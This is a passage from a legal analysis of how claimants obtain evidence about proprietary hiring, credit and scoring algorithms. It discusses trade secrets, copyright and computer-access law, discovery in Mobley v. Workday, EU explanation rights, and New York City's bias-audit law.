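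Rebecca Wexler's *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) argues that courts in criminal cases should not recognise a trade secret privilege, which is a right to withhold evidence. Wexler calls the privilege harmful and ahistorical. Wexler also considers it unnecessary because a defendant is not a business competitor and protective orders, which let the other side see evidence under conditions, already guard against misuse.

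Her argument is also persuasive in civil discrimination cases. Congress did not adopt a trade secret privilege when it enacted the Federal Rules of Evidence in 1975, and federal courts normally weigh a litigant's need for a secret against the harm of disclosing it. California and Texas do have such a privilege, but neither state allows it where it would conceal fraud or cause injustice. A special privilege makes most sense when rivals sue each other and one of them might exploit what it learns. Discrimination claimants can rarely exploit a secret in this way, so ordinary controls on disclosure should be enough. However, a court can more easily justify refusing a marginally useful document to a civil claimant, who usually seeks money or a job, than to a criminal defendant, who may lose his liberty.

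In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, first published in a law review in 2019, Katyal (2026) argues that intellectual property law can prevent civil rights law from dealing with new technology because proprietary algorithms are hard to scrutinize. She doubts that the state will fix this soon and looks to companies to address it through codes of conduct, impact statements and whistleblower protections.

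Whistleblowers are more likely to provide evidence about rules like those at St George's, where an administrator saw the penalties on his screen, than about learned models. An engineer may not know that a learned model disadvantages a group unless someone has tested it, and is less likely to find out if the company keeps racial data away from its modellers. A whistleblower who has legal immunity for disclosing a secret may still lose her job.

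### Copyright and copying for analysis

Researchers outside a company often need to copy the material they study. For instance, they might download 50,000 job advertisements from a recruitment site to compare the language that employers use for different jobs. Copyright may protect the advertisements, although it does not protect facts such as the salary.

American researchers would rely on fair use, a flexible exception to copyright that depends partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. Courts have allowed copying whole books to make them searchable and copying software to study how it works. Giella reports that courts have not settled whether training AI on copyrighted works is fair use. An auditor who copies advertisements to measure patterns in them has a better case than a company whose model may compete with the originals, but a ruling against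 AI training could still make universities more cautious.

EU copyright law has two exceptions for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis of large collections of text or data. Article 3 of the 2019 Copyright Directive covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions doing scientific research on material they can lawfully access, and contracts cannot override it. Article 4 covers everyone else, including journalists and campaign groups, but copyright owners can opt out, so a newspaper may be unable to repeat a university's audit of a website.

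Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the European Commission, describes the scope of both exceptions as uncertain and recommends a broad research exception that neither contracts nor technical locks could override. It also recommends letting researchers share the datasets they mine so that others can reproduce their results. This would be valuable in litigation, where the other side's expert will want to repeat the analysis.

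European law gives more rights to someone who has a licensed copy of a program. The Software Directive lets a lawful user observe, study and test how the program works, and invalidates contract terms that forbid this. The European Court of Justice applied this rule in 2012 in a case that SAS, the company behind the Houston scores, brought against a rival. It held that copyright protects the form in which a program's code is expressed, but not what the program does. Most applicants never get a copy of the program, so they cannot use the right to test it.

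### The ban on breaking digital locks

In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) makes it unlawful to circumvent a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. If a researcher buys hiring software and breaks its encryption to read the model file, her copying might be fair use, but breaking the encryption could still be illegal. Courts disagree about whether the ban applies when no copyright infringement follows.

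Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The exemptions can be quite specific. For example, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* proposes renewing exemptions for unlocking smart televisions and voice assistants so that they work with other software.

In the last triennial rulemaking, the Copyright Office rejected a proposed exemption from the ban on circumvention for "trustworthiness" research on AI systems, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Register accepted that such research was important but found that the ban was not what hindered it. The researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms, including their power to close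 accounts.

That diagnosis was largely right. Someone who tests an online hiring tool sends it applications and reads the results, usually without bypassing a digital lock. An exemption would not have stopped the vendor from closing the tester's account. It would have mattered more for software on the researcher's own computer. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) also classed the proposal as research on generative AI, which produces text or images, so the exemption might not have covered an ordinary credit-scoring model.

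In the rulemaking now under way, the Register of Copyrights intends to recommend renewing every existing Section 1201 exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which will need a full review (U.S. Copyright Office, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The renewals would include the exemption for text and data mining (Association of Research Libraries, *ARL Weekly News Roundup*, 2026).

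The office has grouped the remaining proposals into ten classes. Supporters must submit their evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027, with replies due by 22 March. The office's overview does not list the subjects of all ten classes, so it is unclear whether anyone has renewed the request for an AI research exemption. Anyone who has renewed it will need examples of audits that failed because of a digital lock. Exemptions from this round would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

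### Terms of service and computer-access law

A website's terms of service are a contract with its users. They often forbid false names, automated visits and bulk downloading, which are basic tools of outside audits. For years, American researchers also feared prosecution for breaking these terms. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access, and prosecutors had sometimes argued that this covered breaches of a site's terms.

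In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to test job sites for discrimination by posing as job seekers and employers, which would break the sites' terms. They asked a federal court in Washington, D.C., to protect them from prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The judge held that breaking a site's terms would not by itself violate the act, and dismissed the case because the planned research would therefore not be a crime under it.

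The Supreme Court narrowed the act a year later in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police sergeant had looked up a number plate in exchange for money. The Court held by six votes to three that he had not exceeded authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even if not for that purpose. The test is whether someone may enter a particular part of a system, whatever their purpose. The Court left open whether contracts, as well as technical barriers, can close off part of a system.

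Creating a fake account on a site that anyone can join is unlikely to be a federal crime, but a researcher who borrows an employee's password to reach a vendor's internal dashboard runs a serious risk. State laws and other countries' laws may differ. Britain's Computer Misuse Act, for example, has no general exception for research.

Neither decision prevents a platform from enforcing its terms as a contract. The data company hiQ collected information from public LinkedIn profiles. A federal appeals court decided in 2022 that this probably did not break the computer-access law, but later that year a trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. A platform can also close a researcher's account without going to court, which may end the study.

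Business customers may face tighter restrictions. A vendor's contract can bar an employer from publishing test results, reverse engineering the model or giving outsiders access. An employer that suspects that the software discriminates may then have to choose between breaching its contract and using a system it cannot properly check.

### Researchers' access to platform data in the EU

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets eligible researchers, including some at non-profit organisations, obtain publicly accessible data that a platform's terms of service would otherwise bar them from collecting. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, including Facebook and LinkedIn.

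Academic researchers can also apply to a national regulator for non-public data. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. Detailed rules for these applications took effect in October 2025. A research team could request data on how often men and women saw particular job advertisements and what the platform's software had predicted about those users. With those records, the team would not have to infer viewers' sex or race from their location, as the researchers who studied Facebook did.

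A platform can object that disclosure would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets, but it must suggest another way to provide the data, and the regulator decides. This is much better than letting the company judge its own claim to secrecy.

This access is limited, however, to research on systemic risks in the EU, which include discrimination, or on the measures platforms take against them. People seeking evidence for their own cases cannot use it, and the act does not cover a bank's credit model, an employer's screening software or a benefits agency's systems. Platforms have also been slow to comply. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaches of the act that included obstructing researchers' access to public data. Britain has no equivalent right yet, although a 2025 act lets ministers create one.

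### Telling the barriers apart

Trade secrecy was only one of several obstacles the Houston teachers faced. The district did not have the code, so it could not hand it over. Checking a score also required test results for students across the state, but teachers could see records only for students at their own school. The calculations also had many layers. Even if SAS had published its code, a teacher could not have reproduced her score without the other students' results.

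A claimant who hears that evidence is confidential should therefore ask what exactly prevents its disclosure, because the remedies differ.

| Barrier | Question to ask | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | Could a competitor profit from this item? | Show it only to an expert who must keep it secret |
| Copyright | Does the analysis require a copy? | Rely on an exception, or inspect the item where it is |
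| Contract | Which clause forbids disclosure, and who agreed to it? | Ask the vendor's permission or challenge the clause |
| Privacy | Do the records identify people? | Remove names, or release only totals |
| Technical opacity | Could the vendor itself explain the result? | Run controlled tests on the system |

Privacy is a concern when decision logs contain people's debts or illnesses, but companies sometimes invoke it too readily. In 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements from volunteers, saying that its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required it to act. A senior commission official wrote to the company that the claim was inaccurate and that the settlement did not prevent research in the public interest.

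Contracts are the easiest of these barriers to remove in advance. Before buying a system, a deployer can ask for a copy of every score and its inputs, the right to run test cases, and permission to show the results to courts and independent experts. The vendor can agree to all of this without publishing its code. A single school district may lack the bargaining power to get these terms, as Houston's experience suggests, but a large bank or a national government should be able to insist on them.

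## Obtaining evidence through courts and information rights

A rejected applicant has no contract with the vendor, so she needs some other legal right to the evidence. In the United States, she gets that right mainly by suing. Most courts in continental Europe order much less disclosure, but they may count a company's secrecy against it. Data protection law also entitles people to an explanation of some automated decisions.

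### From complaint to source code in an American lawsuit

An American lawsuit starts with a complaint that sets out what the plaintiff believes happened. The judge takes its factual claims as true but dismisses the case if they don't make a violation plausible. The plaintiff therefore has to describe a system convincingly before she has any right to see it. She may have to rely on the vendor's marketing, outside tests or the timing of her rejections.

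If the court lets the case proceed, the two sides exchange evidence in a stage called discovery. They can demand documents, question witnesses under oath, and send subpoenas (binding demands for evidence) to people outside the case. The discovery order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the usual limits. The evidence must be relevant, not privileged, and proportionate to the needs of the case. Proportionality depends partly on which side has better access to the information, which helps a plaintiff suing a vendor. The federal rules also let a party test or sample what the other side holds, so a plaintiff can ask to run a model as well as read about it.

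A vendor cannot refuse just because the material is a trade secret. It can ask for a protective order, but it has to show that disclosure would cause specific harm, according to a 2026 ruling published by FindLaw. The federal court for northern California has a template for highly sensitive material. Its rules for source code work roughly like this:

1. The vendor puts the code on a computer with no internet connection in a secure room.
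2. The plaintiff names her expert in advance, and the vendor can object, for instance because the expert works for a competitor.
3. The expert reads the code there but may not copy it. She can ask for paper copies of limited portions.
4. The vendor can keep a record of who inspected the code and when.

Access to the source code may be enough for an expert to examine a hand-written program like the one at St George's. The code for a learned model mostly shows how the vendor trained and ran it, so the expert also needs the weights of the version that scored the plaintiff, a sample of real inputs, and permission to run test cases.

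### Workday's tools and the agent theory

A plaintiff can get a long way through these stages and still lack the central evidence, as *Mobley v. Workday* shows. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and never got one. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. The case now concerns four tools, which each employer can turn on or off.

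| Tool | What it does | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate Skills Match | Compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and reports a match such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low" | Workday denies that this is a recommendation |
| Workday Assessment Connector | Allegedly learns which candidates an employer disfavours and recommends fewer people like them | Workday says it only links to other companies' AI |
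| Spotlight | Rates how well an application fits the job requirements | Comes from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024 |
| Fetch | Suggests people for open jobs | Also comes from HiredScore |

Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because it did not identify a specific practice that caused a disparity or show that discrimination law covered Workday. Mobley then filed a more detailed complaint. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the judge found it plausible because of the number of rejections, their timing, and the claim that Workday had trained its software on biased data. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, as The Deep Dive's *Federal Court Orders Workday to Reveal Employers in AI Hiring Discrimination Case* reports.

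These facts were enough for a complaint but would be weak evidence at trial. The late-night email suggests that the decision was automated, but not that it was biased. The number of rejections is also hard to interpret. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) gives figures that the plaintiffs attribute to a Workday witness: in 2024, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. At that rate, about one person in 2,700 would fail 100 times in a row by chance. If an applicant's chance were only 2% each time, more than one in eight would.

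Workday argued that it was only a software supplier. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), Judge Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims and rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency. But federal discrimination law also covers an employer's agents, and she held that Workday could be one if employers had given it their traditional job of rejecting applicants. As Law and the Workplace (2024) summarises her reasoning, employers could otherwise delegate discriminatory screening to software whose makers would escape liability. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), the EEOC supported Mobley at this stage, citing AI guidance that it later deleted.

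The judge contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet program. An employer could use a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, but the spreadsheet's maker would have no part in deciding whom to hire. The distinction is sensible, but it is less clear when a tool learns from an employer's own past choices, because the vendor could argue that its model only repeats what the employer wanted.

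### The 2025 age collective and the HiredScore order

Under the federal age discrimination law, workers can sue together in a collective action, which each person has to join. On 16 May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally approved one for people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) defines this phrase in three parts:

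- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- Workday passed the result to the employer or automatically rejected the applicant.

Someone whom an employer screened only on criteria it chose itself falls outside the group, because Workday then resembles the spreadsheet.

Workday objected that employers configure the tools differently and that many applicants were unqualified. The judge replied that the main question was the same for everyone: whether the system disadvantages people over 40. Members did not have to show that they would have got the job, since the alleged harm was having to compete on unequal terms. Workday also said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, so the notice could invite hundreds of millions of people to sue. The judge reasoned that a company can't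 avoid notice just because the discrimination it allegedly committed was widespread. But the standard at this stage is low, and she had not yet decided whether any disparity existed.

The parties then disagreed about HiredScore. Workday argued that it had bought the company only recently and that HiredScore's products used different algorithms. On 29 July 2025 the judge included applicants whom HiredScore's AI features had scored, ranked or screened, and left Workday's objections for later. Workday had to identify the customers that had turned these features on. This let the plaintiffs learn which employers to ask for records, which no applicant could have found out alone. Workday supplied a customer list on 7 October.

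### The discovery order of 29 May 2026

Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who handles discovery disputes in the case against Workday, denied the plaintiffs' requests for the company's bias tests of its tools and for its customers' applicant records. She granted their request for reports on Workday's own workforce (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*).

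**Bias tests.** Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. It normally does not cover facts, so a company can't hide what an employee saw by having the employee tell its lawyer. The plaintiffs suing Workday argued that the data and code from its bias tests were facts. *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, by Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers, explains why they lost. Workday's in-house counsel stated that its lawyers had selected the data, that the tests of Candidate Skills Match served mainly to inform legal advice, and that no regulator had received the results. Judge Beeler relied on a 2004 case that distinguished raw data from a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it, because those choices can reveal the lawyer's thinking.

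That reasoning is stronger for the choice of data than for the results. A table of match ratings by race would reveal little about a lawyer's thinking, and Workday could perhaps have produced one without explaining how its lawyers chose the sample. But the judge treated the data, code and results alike.

The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had waived the privilege by advertising its bias testing in an "AI Fact Sheet". Judge Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not waive it. In June a spokesperson again mentioned testing, saying that Workday tests its products "to confirm our tools do not harm protected groups" (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). That purpose sounds more like quality control than legal advice, though the spokesperson may have meant other tests. If Workday relies on its test results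 to defend itself in court, it will probably have to disclose the evidence behind them.

A party has to produce applicant records only if they are in its "possession, custody, or control". Workday's standard contract says that customers own their data. It allows Workday to disclose the data when the law requires, but lets a customer go to court to prevent disclosure. The judge therefore found that Workday had no legal right to get the data on demand, and so did not control it (Favro, *AI Governance*).

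A year earlier, Judge Lin had thought Workday could probably access the same data to notify members of the age collective, because the contracts had an exception for court orders. The two rulings do not strictly contradict each other, since finding people to notify is different from handing over their records. Still, it is odd that a court order might allow Workday to use the data for notification when the plaintiffs could not get an order for the records themselves.

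Workday had to produce its EEO-1 workforce reports and its filings as a federal contractor. It uses its own AI tools to hire staff, so these documents could show whether it knew about possible disparities. They are a poor substitute for the other evidence because they do not cover applicants, and a disparate impact claim does not depend on what Workday knew.

Judge Lin reviewed the order at the plaintiffs' request. On 24 June she called it "well-reasoned" and let the privilege ruling stand, but she sent back the question of whether Workday possessed the applicant records simply because they were on its servers. The court decided in July that it did not, according to Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*. The records are in separate, password-protected customer accounts, which Workday's contracts forbid it to access freely.

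The plaintiffs can still subpoena the employers, but some employers that received subpoenas told them to ask Workday instead. In January 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) criticised the plaintiffs' lawyers for sending no subpoenas in the three months after they received the customer list. The lawyers had also never filed the arguments about the bias tests and customer data that Judge Beeler requested in May 2025.

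| Evidence | Who has it | Main obstacle | Other ways to get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias tests of Candidate Skills Match | Workday | Privilege | Have the plaintiffs' expert run new tests |
| Applications, scores and outcomes | Employers, in accounts on Workday's servers | Contracts that divide control | Subpoena each employer |
| Applicants' ages | Nobody, in many cases | Missing records | Estimate age from graduation dates |
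| Workday's workforce reports | Workday | None since the May order | Not needed |

### The June ruling and the fight over class certification

On 22 June 2026 Judge Lin let the plaintiffs add claims under California law, even for people who lived and applied for jobs elsewhere. The plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Under a 2023 California Supreme Court decision, an agent can be directly liable for its own part in discrimination, so the claims do not depend on each employer's liability. The state claims would also survive a narrower reading of federal law.

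*California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that the judge also allowed a claim that the tools use signs of medical leave or treatment as proxies for disability. In March she had dismissed an earlier version, in which a plaintiff with cancer and asthma did not explain how software could detect her conditions. *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* (Bussing) notes that the March ruling also confirmed that job applicants can bring age claims based on disparate impact, a point on which federal courts disagree. But in June the judge struck out the theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the same tools on its own applicants.

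The plaintiffs asked on 14 September to represent nationwide classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit* (2026) summarises Workday's filings. The company says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of those people. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from discovery contained no ages, and gave no opinion on causation.

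These gaps are serious, but they partly reflect the barriers to discovery. To test for an effect of age, an expert needs to know which applicants were over 40, which features were on and who advanced. Suppose 30% of younger applicants and 24% of older ones advance at employers that use a feature, while 30% and 29% advance at employers that don't use it. The difference in rates is 6 percentage points with the feature and 1 point without it, so the feature may account for 5 points if the employers are otherwise similar.

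Workday makes a much cruder comparison. It points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. Since most applications fail anyway, this is weak evidence on whether the feature made older applicants fail more often, but it does undermine the argument that repeated rejections alone point to Workday's AI. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

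### Privilege and the case for protecting candid tests

Privilege, rather than trade secrecy, kept the most important evidence from the plaintiffs in *Mobley*. A protective order would have dealt with most of Workday's concerns about competitors, but it can't overcome privilege. A plaintiff's need for the evidence can outweigh a claim of trade secrecy, but generally not a claim of privilege.

In 2025 Workday argued that its test data were also attorney work product, meaning material prepared for a lawsuit. A plaintiff can sometimes get factual work product if she has a substantial need for it and no reasonable alternative. Attorney–client privilege has no such exception, so which doctrine applies can determine whether she sees any test results.

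The argument for protecting internal tests is that companies will otherwise avoid running them, for fear of creating evidence against themselves. Privilege lets a vendor's lawyers ask blunt questions and recommend changes without giving plaintiffs material to use in court. This could benefit even applicants who never sue, because a vendor has to find a problem before it can fix it.

Privilege protects a company's bias tests from disclosure whether or not the company fixes the problems they reveal. It also lets a company advertise that it tests for bias while withholding the figures. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has a better compromise. Since 1996 it has protected some tests that lenders run on themselves, such as sending in matched testers, provided the lender corrects any likely violation it finds. The lender loses the protection if it uses the results in its defence. The Act doesn't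 protect statistics drawn from existing loan files, which excludes most tests of models, but Congress could make protection for those tests depend on the same duty to correct violations.

Until then, plaintiffs can ask to run their own tests. Privilege over Workday's analysis does not make the model privileged. An expert who submitted matched applications under a protective order could measure how Candidate Skills Match treats different names or career histories without learning what Workday's lawyers thought. The expert would still need real applicant records to measure disparate impact.

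### The SafeRent settlement

A lawsuit over tenant screening ended without anyone establishing in court how the model worked. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in 2021 with a housing voucher that would have covered much of her rent. SafeRent's software gave her a score of 324 and recommended that the landlord decline her. The report did not explain how the software had calculated the score. She offered references showing that she had paid rent on time for years, but the management company said it could not override the result.

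Louis and another tenant sued SafeRent, arguing that its score relied heavily on credit history and ignored vouchers, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. In 2023 a federal judge allowed their main housing discrimination claim against SafeRent to proceed, even though landlords made the final decisions. The company settled for about $2.3 million in 2024 without admitting fault. It also agreed that for five years it would not give landlords scores for voucher holders unless an independent organisation had validated the score.

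The plaintiffs had a simpler case to make than Mobley does. They could identify one relevant fact that the score allegedly left out, and explain why it mattered to a landlord, without knowing any of the score's weights. Mobley's lawyers have to show what several tools did at hundreds of employers. However, a settlement sets no precedent, and this one did not establish how much of the racial gap came from ignoring vouchers.

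### What European courts infer from secrecy

Claimants in most EU countries cannot demand documents as broadly as claimants in the United States can. EU law partly makes up for this by letting courts treat secrecy as a reason to shift the burden of proof.

In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish company paid the same basic wage to everyone in a grade but added individual supplements for qualities such as flexibility and training. Workers could not tell how the company calculated the supplements. Their union compared the pay of 157 workers and found that men earned 6.85% more on average than women. The European Court of Justice held that when a pay system is completely opaque and women earn less on average across a fairly large group, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate.

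An employer that set bonuses with an unexplained score would be in much the same position as the employer in *Danfoss*. It could not win just by saying that nobody understood the model. But secrecy alone was not enough in *Danfoss*, and the union also needed average pay figures. Someone who has only her own rejection letter has no such figures.

In *Meister* (2012), a software developer born in Russia applied twice for the same job in Germany. The company rejected her both times without an interview or an explanation. She suspected discrimination by sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked to see the file of whoever got the job. The EU Court of Justice held that EU law gave her no right to this information. But a national court could count a refusal to disclose anything as one of the facts that suggest discrimination, alongside her evident qualifications and the lack of an interview.

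The German courts still rejected her claim. A refusal to disclose therefore helps mainly when a claimant already has other evidence, and a company can weaken the inference of discrimination by disclosing some information, such as the criteria it used. A claimant should ask specific questions in writing, so that a court can see exactly what the company declined to answer.

British courts can go further by ordering disclosure. In *Science Research Council v Nassé* (1979), the House of Lords held that confidentiality alone does not exempt documents from disclosure in a discrimination case, and that the tribunal should inspect them and decide whether a fair hearing requires it. In *West Midlands Passenger Transport Executive v Singh* (1988), the Court of Appeal let a man who had been refused promotion obtain figures on the ethnic origins of other applicants for similar posts, which is the kind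 of evidence Meister could not get.

### The right to an explanation

The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions about them that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In two rulings, the Court of Justice decided who must give this information and what it should contain.

The first case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The bureau told her the score and described its method in general terms, but said the inputs and their weights were trade secrets. It also argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could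 not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

This deals well with one form of divided control but may help less with hiring software. A vendor that handles applications only on an employer's instructions is usually a "processor" under the GDPR, so applicants have to ask the employer for an explanation, and the employer may know little about the model. A company can also argue that its recruiters give the score little weight, and the applicant may have no way to check.

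The second ruling, in February 2025, concerned a mobile phone company that had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the credit firm had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. It might be suitable to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

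Suppose a firm requires a score of 60 and an applicant gets 54. The firm could tell her that frequent changes of address took 10 points off her score and that she would have passed with one fewer move. She could then check whether her address history was right and see how much it affected her score. Eric Loomis could check his own answers but could not see how much they affected his score.

Dun & Bradstreet had claimed that a fuller answer would reveal trade secrets. The court held that a company that makes this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the applicant can see. A country may not have a rule, as Austria did, that normally lets trade secrets defeat such requests. The judges gave no formula for weighing these interests, so outcomes will probably vary. A regulator could, for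 example, allow a description of the main factors and their effects but withhold the exact weights.

This procedure prevents a company from deciding what counts as secret. However, the applicant may have to rely on an official's reading of the material, whereas an American protective order can let her own expert examine it. The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to have the deployers of many high-risk systems explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements.

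British courts are not bound by either ruling, because both came after Brexit, but they may take them into account.

### Why an explanation rarely proves a group disparity

An explanation can be good evidence of direct discrimination, for instance if a lender admits that the applicant would have got the loan if she had been a man. A claim of indirect discrimination also requires evidence about other people.

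Suppose a lender tells a woman that it would have accepted her if she had been in her job for two more years. She may have a strong claim if 40% of female applicants and 15% of male applicants fail this requirement, but she probably has none if 20% of each group fail it. The lender would send her the same explanation in both cases.

A person's right of access does not normally cover other people's data. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, an expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to provide other people's anonymised scores so that someone could check whether its explanation was accurate. The Court of Justice said that disputes over third parties' data should also go to the authority or court, to weigh the competing interests. A list of scores that left out sex and ethnicity would still not reveal a gap between groups.

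People can pool the data they receive. In 2018 the German campaign OpenSCHUFA asked volunteers to donate their credit reports, and journalists analysed more than 2,000 of them. The reports helped to show how scoring worked, but like other donated data, they could not establish how SCHUFA treated men and women in general.

An explanation of a single decision can help a claimant work out which statistics to look for. If she learns that frequent moves lower her credit score, for example, she can use official figures on how often different ethnic groups move. In Europe, those figures might be enough to require the lender to justify the rule, even if it never discloses how it scored anyone else.

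## Required audits, regulators' inspections and proofs that keep the model secret

A claimant who can't see a company's model may still benefit if someone else has checked it. The law can make the company hire an auditor and publish the results, or let a regulator inspect the system in confidence. Cryptographers are also developing ways for a company to prove a fact about its model without revealing the model.

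### What New York City's hiring law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using certain automated hiring or promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit on their websites and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using a tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

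The auditor calculates a rate for each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two. The rate is the selection rate if the tool selects people, or the share of the group that scored above the median for the whole sample if the tool scores them. The auditor then uses these rates to calculate each group's adverse impact ratio.

An auditor who uses the median doesn't need to know the employer's threshold, but the median can hide a large disparity. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 52 of the men and 48 of the women score above the median. The published ratio is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 14 of them are men, the ratio that matters to applicants is 0.43.

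The city's rules bar an auditor who helped to build, sell or use the tool, who works for the employer or vendor during the audit, or who has a material financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope for more work. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, describe an auditor who reported that tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published report in which this auditor had failed a tool, although employers may not publish the failures.

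The summary gives the source of the data, the number of applicants, the rates and ratios, and how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. It doesn't have to describe the model. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3, keep using the tool and still comply.

### How employers have responded

In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the required documents from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that 18 of the employers had published an audit, 13 had published a notice to candidates, and 11 had published both.

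These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

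Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 for a year, whereas a low ratio could help a plaintiff bring a much larger discrimination claim. In interviews by Groves and colleagues, which Wright and colleagues cite, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer in New York removed a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may have stopped using the tool.

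Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios among 386. The results differ partly because one report can contain 30 ratios, and a single low one puts the whole audit in the 53%. All the low ratios in Gerchick and colleagues' collection came from comparisons involving race.

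The published figures are often poor evidence about the employer that posts them. The rules let an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool, and Gerchick and colleagues found many identical results in reports from different companies. It was often impossible to tell how much of the data came from the employer posting the report. Sixteen percent of the reports instead used "test data", which the rules allow when there is too little real data. Some auditors had generated applicants' scores at random, so those scores can't show how the tool treats anyone.

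Missing demographic data is a more common problem, affecting 83% of the audits. If *s* of a group's *n* known applicants were selected and *x* applicants' group is unknown, the group's true selection rate must lie between these limits:

*s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)*

Suppose a tool selects 50% of white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, and that 30 more applicants didn't state their race. If all 30 were Black and the tool rejected them, the Black selection rate would be 35% and the ratio 0.69. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.15. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest possible ratios wherever an audit gave the necessary figures, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The 70% figure is a worst case, because the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers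 assumed that these applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the known applicants, the share fell to 28%.

### Faults in the law and faults in its enforcement

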